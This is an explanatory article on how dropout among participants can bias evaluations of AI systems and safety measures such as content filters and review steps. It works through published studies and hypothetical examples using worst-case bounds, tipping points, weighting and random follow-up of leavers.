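The easiest checks use records the study already has, so evaluators can learn a lot about dropout without contacting anyone who left. These checks can reveal attrition bias but rarely rule it out. Other methods calculate how much the missing people could change the result. The most convincing methods directly measure the people who dropped out or keep them in the evaluation from the start.

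### Where 466 people went

Counting people at every stage, from first contact to final score, takes almost no effort. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports most of these counts. The study tested whether talking aloud with an AI for up to 12 minutes changes people's opinions about feminism. Three groups talked with GPT-4o, which took one side with the first group, the other side with the second and neither side with the third. A control group recorded their own views.

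| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Accepted the study on Prolific | 1,082 |
| Passed the first attention check | 870 |
| Completed the study | 684 |
| Included in the analysis | 616 |

The analysis is missing 43% of the people who accepted and 29% of those who passed the attention check. Of those who passed the check, 21% did not finish the study.

Of the 254 people who passed the check but are missing from the analysis, 107 never opened the web page for the conversation, 92 opened it but had no conversation, and 55 talked for about three minutes on average. Frantzi and colleagues conclude that technical difficulties probably caused most of the loss. They may be right, but the log looks the same whether a participant's microphone failed or they chose not to discuss feminism with a computer.

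A count like this is most useful when broken down by group, because readers otherwise can't see whether one version of the conversation drove more people away. In their attrition analysis, Frantzi and colleagues report a statistical test instead of those numbers.

### A p-value of 0.064

A test comparing dropout across the four groups gave a p-value of 0.064. If the assigned group had no effect on dropout, differences at least this large would occur about six times in 100. Frantzi and colleagues took the result to suggest that dropout was not systematically related to the assigned group.

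A p-value just above the usual cut-off of 0.05 is weak evidence that dropout rates differed between the groups, and it is not evidence that they were equal. If the study had started with about 940 people instead of 870, the same dropout rates would have given a p-value below 0.05. The published test statistic implies that, if the four groups were of similar size at the start, the highest dropout rate was roughly 8 to 12 percentage points above the lowest.

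Whether a gap of that size matters depends on how many people left overall. The What Works Clearinghouse used to apply fixed limits of 20% for overall dropout and 7 percentage points for the gap between groups. It replaced them with a model in which everyone has a hidden tendency to respond that correlates with the outcome. The Clearinghouse uses the model to calculate how large an effect dropout alone would create, and tolerates up to 0.05 standard deviations.

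It tabulated the bias for gaps of 0, 2, 5, 7 and 10 points. The table below shows the largest of these gaps that stays within the limit.

| Overall dropout | Cautious assumptions | Optimistic assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 10 points |
| 20% | 5 points | 10 points |
| 30% | 2 points | 7 points |
| 40% | 2 points | 5 points |

With 29% missing, the voice study probably exceeds even the optimistic limit for its two most different groups, but the likely bias is modest. Under the cautious assumptions, a 12-percentage-point gap in attrition would create a false effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.3 points on the study's 0-to-10 scale. That could matter for a small shift in opinion but not a large one.

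The Clearinghouse designed these limits for schools, and they may be too lenient for safety measures. In the three education trials it examined, the correlation between test scores and the tendency to respond never exceeded 0.28. Pupils often leave a trial because their families move, which may have little to do with their reading. But people who quit because they can't cope with a safety measure leave because of the very thing the evaluator wants to measure. The Clearinghouse recommends cautious assumptions when dropout is likely to depend on participants' choices.

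A study that exceeds the attrition limit can still count as evidence "with reservations" if the people who remained in each group were similar at the start. Checking this requires comparing which people left each group, as well as how many left.

### Ten per cent lost from each group

*Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra, 2022) reviewed how economists check for attrition bias. Among 77 experiments that lost at least 1% of their participants, 79% compared dropout rates between groups, but only 61% compared the baseline traits of those who stayed or of those who left. Nearly three in ten relied on dropout rates alone.

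Equal attrition rates can hide a bias when a programme keeps some people in and drives others out. Ghanem and colleagues mention a remedial maths programme in public schools. Struggling pupils might drop out of school without the extra help, while the parents of strong pupils might move them to private schools if the programme makes classes larger. Suppose each group has 100 pupils and the programme doesn't change anyone's score.

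| Pupils | Number in each group | Score | Stay if offered the programme | Stay if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 10 | 20 | Yes | No |
| Average | 80 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Strong | 10 | 80 | No | Yes |

Each group loses 10% of its pupils. The remaining pupils average 46.7 with the programme and 53.3 without it, so a programme with no effect appears to lower scores by 6.6 points. An evaluation of a content filter could be biased in a similar way if people whose harmless requests were blocked left the filtered group, while people upset by unfiltered material left the other group.

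Equal rates are reassuring if the measure can affect staying in only one direction, which is also the assumption behind Lee bounds.

Unequal dropout rates need not cause bias. In the review-step example, suppose 31% of users dropped out of one version, evenly across skill levels, and nobody dropped out of another version that worked equally well. Both would have a measured catch rate of 48%, so rejecting the comparison because of the 31-point gap would discard a sound result.

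### Stayers and leavers in Mexico

A better test compares the outcome, measured before the study began, across four sets of people: those who stayed and those who left in each of the two groups. Ghanem and colleagues demonstrate it with Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families if their children attended school and the family visited health centres. Researchers had randomly chosen which of 506 communities would get the programme first, and they later lost track of 18% of the children and 16% of the adults.

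| Before the programme | Stayed, programme | Stayed, control | Left, programme | Left, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children enrolled in school | 87.8% | 87.4% | 61.5% | 60.5% |
| Adults in paid work | 46.3% | 46.8% | 47.2% | 48.6% |

For school enrolment, the stayers in the two groups had started out alike, and so had the leavers. This supports the estimate that the programme raised enrolment by 4.6 percentage points among children the researchers could find again. But the missing children had been far less likely to attend school at the start, so the programme could have affected them quite differently. For paid work, the stayers and leavers in both groups had all started out similar, so the test gives no reason to doubt that the result applies to everyone.

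The same study can therefore pass a test for attrition bias on one outcome and fail it on another. Ghanem and colleagues applied their tests to four published experiments with high dropout and found no sign of bias in about two-thirds of the outcomes. For the others, the groups still looked comparable among the participants who stayed, but those participants did not represent everyone who had started.

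Most researchers who compare traits use less information than this. In the review, 68% of them looked only at stayers. Three-quarters tested an average of 17 traits separately without allowing for the number of tests. If the traits were unrelated to each other, 17 tests would produce at least one false alarm 58% of the time, so a real difference is easy to dismiss as chance. Ghanem and colleagues recommend choosing a few relevant traits in advance. An earlier measurement of the outcome is usually the best choice. The voice study had one, people's opinion on feminism before the conversation, but its attrition analysis doesn't compare stayers and leavers on it.

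Ghanem and colleagues stress that passing even the four-way test proves little, because a trait can affect the outcome after the study begins without having affected it before. This is a particular weakness for safety measures, because nobody has struggled with a review step before a company introduces it. Two groups of users could match perfectly on age, experience and past use of the product even though the people with the least patience for prompts had already left one of them.

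### Between 39% and 70%

Worst-case bounds need no assumption about why people left. In the review-step example, the 690 users who kept the step on caught 56.5% of bad actions, which contributes 39 percentage points to the average for all 1,000. The other 310 might have caught anywhere from none to all of their bad actions if they had kept the step on.

**lowest: 0.69 × 56.5% + 0.31 × 0% = 39%**

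**highest: 0.69 × 56.5% + 0.31 × 100% = 70%**

The range includes the true figure in the example, 48%, along with many other figures. For an outcome measured from 0% to 100%, the range is as wide as the share of people who are missing, however many users the company recruits.

When two groups are compared, the widths of their ranges add together. The experiments in Ghanem and colleagues' review lost 15% of their participants on average. If each of two groups lost that many, the range for the difference between them on a yes-or-no outcome would be 30 percentage points wide. Few safety measures have effects large enough for a range that wide to exclude zero.

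An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that the leavers would have caught no more than the stayers on average, which lowers the upper limit from 70% to 57%. The assumption is reasonable when people leave because they find the step difficult. It would be wrong if the most careful users left because they were tired of reading every prompt.

The range matters only if the step is compulsory. With an off switch, the answer is still 39%.

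### Ratings above five out of five

Another approach is to calculate what the missing people would have to be like to overturn the conclusion. Suppose an employer will make the review step compulsory if users would catch at least 45% of bad actions. Stayers contribute 39 percentage points, so the 310 leavers would have to contribute the other six, which means catching at least 19%. This 19% is called the tipping point. The employer can then judge whether leavers would do that well, which people often find easier than judging a range.

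Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, used the method to check a disappointing result. They had tested two versions of an AI facilitator that guides discussions among three strangers. One followed instructions the researchers had written, and the other followed rules an AI had learned from records of earlier discussions. Participants rated how much the facilitator helped their group to be productive, and the version with learned rules scored lower, at 3.66 out of 5 compared with 3.96.

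Liu and colleagues tested whether missing ratings could explain the learned version's lower average by replacing every missing rating for both versions with a 5. The learned version still averaged lower, at 3.99 compared with 4.15. Its missing ratings would have had to average 5.65 to close the gap, which is impossible on a five-point scale.

But that figure depends on also giving the written version's missing ratings a 5. Readers can use the published averages to calculate the tipping point under other assumptions.

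| Average missing rating, written version | Average needed for the learned version to catch up |
|---|---|
| 5 (the published check) | 5.65 |
| 3.96 (the same as its observed ratings) | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 |

In the second row, nearly everyone missing from the learned version's study would have had to give that version the highest rating. That is unlikely, particularly if people left because they disliked the facilitator, but possible, so a study that reports a tipping point should vary the assumption for both groups.

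The published averages also imply that about 18% of ratings were missing for the written version and 25% for the learned one, although Liu and colleagues report that retention was, if anything, higher for the learned version. A count by group at each stage would clear up this discrepancy. The researchers also tested the two versions in separate studies instead of assigning people to them at random, a weakness that no tipping point can address. The people who were given the learned version had expected less of AI facilitators from the start.

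### Counting leavers as unchanged

When a study measures people before and after a treatment, researchers can fill in a missing second measurement with the first. Costello and colleagues did this in their experiments on conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, 32 people left the group that talked with an AI about their belief, 3 left the group that debated cats and dogs with an AI, and nobody left the group that read a list of facts. In the second experiment, the same groups lost 28, 12 and 3 people. The group that talked about their belief was twice as large as each of the others, so the two conversation groups lost a similar share of people in the second experiment.

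Counting these people as unchanged assumes the conversation had no effect on them, which pulls the estimated effect towards zero. If a tenth of a group leaves and belief falls by 7 points among the rest, the average fall for the whole group is 6.3 points.

The assumption would be too generous if the conversation annoyed people so much that they left more convinced than before. In the first experiment, belief fell by about 7 points out of 100 relative to the group that discussed pets. The analysis covered 235 believers who had been due to discuss their theory. Even if all 32 leavers were among them, the leavers' belief would need to have risen by about 51 points on average to cancel the effect. Believers started at around 65 out of 100, so most had no room for such a rise, and dropout can't account for the result.

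Counting leavers as unchanged is cautious when researchers want to show that a measure works, but incautious when they want to show that it does no harm. For example, a trial might test whether a warning about AI makes people distrust accurate news. If the people whom the warning makes most suspicious leave, recording them as unchanged would hide the harm.

The method also needs an earlier measurement of the same thing to carry forward, and nobody has a catch rate from before the review step existed.

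### Weighting by the chance of staying

Weighting uses the people who stayed to represent similar people who left. In the review-step example, each struggler who stayed counted as five people. Researchers seldom know the chance of staying as exactly as in that example, so they predict it for each person from what the study recorded. Each person's weight is one divided by that predicted chance.

Adjusting for dropout can change a conclusion. A month after their second experiment, Costello and colleagues surveyed 872 of the 1,042 believers again. Those who had talked with the AI about their theory scored 3.33 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories than the other two groups combined, a barely significant difference (p = 0.044). But whether people came back seemed to depend partly on their group and on their beliefs after the conversation. When the researchers weighted the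 data to allow for this, the difference shrank to 2.34 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.16). They describe the longer-term evidence as suggestive, which seems right.

Weights correct only for what the researchers recorded. In the review-step example, suppose the company knows only each user's age and job, and neither is related to who struggles. The model then predicts a 69% chance of staying for everyone, so all the weights are equal and the weighted catch rate is still 56.5%.

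Partial information about who will struggle helps less than one might expect. Suppose a skill test, given before users start, correctly labels two-thirds of those who will struggle as weak and six-sevenths of the others as strong.

| Test result | Started | Stayed | Catch rate of stayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 300 | 130 | 47.7% |
| Strong | 700 | 560 | 58.6% |

Weighting each row by the number who started gives 0.3 × 47.7% + 0.7 × 58.6% = 55.3%. This removes only about 1.2 of the 8.5 points of error, even though the test is fairly accurate. The users labelled weak who stayed were mostly capable people whom the test had misjudged, so they are poor substitutes for the strugglers who left.

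Recording users' difficulties directly, before anyone drops out, works much better. A company could plant a few harmless test actions in each user's first days with the review step and note who catches them. It could also log how long users take over each prompt and whether they complain. Weights based on this early record would bring the estimate much closer to 48%.

Weights also become unstable when few users of a given type remain. If users of one type have a 2% chance of staying, each one who stays counts as fifty, and a single odd result can move the average. If none of them stay, weighting can't correct for their absence.

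### Sixty-two leavers

Measuring some of the leavers costs more than any of these calculations, but it replaces a guess with data. In the review-step example, the company could pick 62 of the 310 leavers at random, a fifth of them, and pay them to turn the step back on for a week. If they catch 29% of bad actions, the estimate for all 1,000 users is:

**0.69 × 56.5% + 0.31 × 29% = 48%**

This is the true figure, and an estimate of it would be accurate to within about two points with a reasonable number of test actions per person. Worst-case bounds for the same users were 31 points wide. A small sample of leavers is enough because they make up less than a third of the total, so an error of three points in their average changes the final figure by less than one point.

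The sample has to be random. If the company instead emailed all 310 leavers and 62 replied, it would have the same number of people, but they might be the ones who had minded the step least. The company would do better to spend its money on persuading a few randomly chosen leavers to respond than on reaching as many as possible.

The company will still fail to reach some of the chosen people. If it reaches 50 of the 62, and those 50 catch 29%, the other 12 represent about 19% of the leavers, or 6% of all users. Applying worst-case bounds only to that 6% puts the overall catch rate between 46% and 52%. That range is narrow enough for most decisions, and the employer with a threshold of 45% could go ahead. If the company had reached only 15 of the 62, the range would be about 23 points wide, and the follow-up would have achieved little.

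Following up leavers changes their situation, too. Someone paid to use the step for a week, who knows the company is watching, may take more care than an employee who has to use it every day. Asking leavers why they left also helps, though people don't always know or say.

### The same 460 people

Companies can use records they already keep to run some of these checks on their products. The simplest is to follow a fixed group of users instead of averaging over whoever is active each month. In the earlier example of a product that lost its badly served users, the measured error rate fell from 14.0% to 11.2% in a year, and about 460 of the original 1,000 users remained. The company's records would show that the error rate for those who remained was already 11.2% in the first month, while the rate for the 540 who left was 16.4%.

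That comparison shows that the whole improvement came from departures. It works because it compares each user with their own past. The result would be less clear if people learned to use the product better over time, since a fall among the stayers could then be real without showing how the leavers would have done.

The timing of departures can also suggest why users left. If 1% of users leave on an ordinary day but 6% leave on the day after they first encounter a new filter, the extra 5% probably left because of the filter. It is better to measure from each user's first encounter than from the filter's release date, because a release often contains other changes. Timing was also informative in the misinformation trial, where most of the people who quit did so at the briefing stage.

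Even if departures spike after a filter triggers, the filter may not be the cause. People who trigger it differ from people who don't, and some of them might have left soon anyway. The filter could also drive users away without causing a spike, because they may put up with it for weeks before they find a replacement.

### Randomising accounts

A company can test whether a safety measure, such as a filter, causes users to leave by giving it to randomly chosen accounts and counting every account in its original group, including those that become inactive. It should randomise accounts instead of sessions, because otherwise the same user might get the filter on Monday and not on Tuesday. If the filter made that user give up on Monday, they would be missing from Tuesday's unfiltered sessions too. Both kinds of session would lose the same people, so the comparison would show no effect on departures.

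Where colleagues share settings, the company may need to randomise whole organisations. It also has to watch for people who open a second account to escape the measure.

Keeping the leavers in the analysis doesn't reveal what they did afterwards. Suppose a company tests a filter on 20,000 accounts for three months.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts assigned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
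| Still active at the end | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Harmful conversations | 475 | 240 |
| Harmful conversations per 100 active accounts | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Harmful conversations per 100 assigned accounts | 4.75 | 2.4 |

The last row counts all users in the group they were assigned to, as is usually advised. This makes the filter look even better than it does in the row above, because inactive accounts produce no harmful conversations that the company can see. But the filter drove away an extra 1,500 users, and some may have taken their requests to a competitor.

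The tipping point is the amount of harm elsewhere that would cancel the filter's benefit. The filter prevented 235 harmful conversations on the company's own product. If the extra 1,500 people who left had 235 such conversations elsewhere, or about 16 for every 100 people, the total harm would be unchanged. That is roughly three times the rate among users without the filter. It would be surprising in an ordinary group of users, but believable if most of those who left wanted what the filter blocked. The company could survey a random sample of those who left, though people may not admit to having harmful conversations.

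For benefits, the as-assigned figure is easier to interpret. If the company wants to know how many tasks people complete with its product, zero is the correct count for an inactive account.

### What a report should disclose

Most of these checks depend on numbers that only the evaluator has. A report on a safety measure should give:

- the number of people in each group at every stage, including those whom the researchers excluded and why;
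- when people left and what they had just seen or done;
- the leavers' earlier answers or behaviour next to those of the stayers;
- whom the main result describes, and the as-assigned result if that is different;
- how the analysis treats missing outcomes, with worst-case bounds or a tipping point;
- any attempt to follow up leavers, with the number chosen and the number reached;
- for tests of AI models, the coverage for each model and the rule for scoring refusals.
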